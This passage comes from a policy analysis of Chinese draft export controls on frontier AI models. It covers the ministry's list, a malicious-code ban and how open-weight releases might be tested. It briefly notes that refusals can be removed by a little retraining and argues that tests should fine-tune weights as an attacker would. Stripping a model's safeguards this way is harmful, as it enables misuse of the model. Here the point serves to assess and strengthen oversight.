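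For general-purpose models, the draft supports the second reading more than the first. It resembles Chen Bing's middle tier in identifying frontier models and subjecting them to export control, but it omits the security assessment that tier was supposed to include. The malicious-code ban is better evidence of a wish to prevent misuse, although its value depends on how broadly officials apply it to models that can do many other things. Each reading may be true of different ministries, or of different items on the same list.

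A test requirement would also fall short if the commerce ministry borrowed the question bank used for domestic chatbots, because developers would improve refusals that a little retraining can remove. To replace the pressure that buyers don't apply, officials would need to retrain the weights before testing them, as an attacker would, and be willing to stop a release that did badly. That could mean holding back a Chinese model days before a summit where the country's leaders planned to praise it. DeepSeek's December policy, which has a separate approval for open weights, at least allows the company to hold back its own models. The ministry's published rules do not yet commit it to stopping a release that tests badly.
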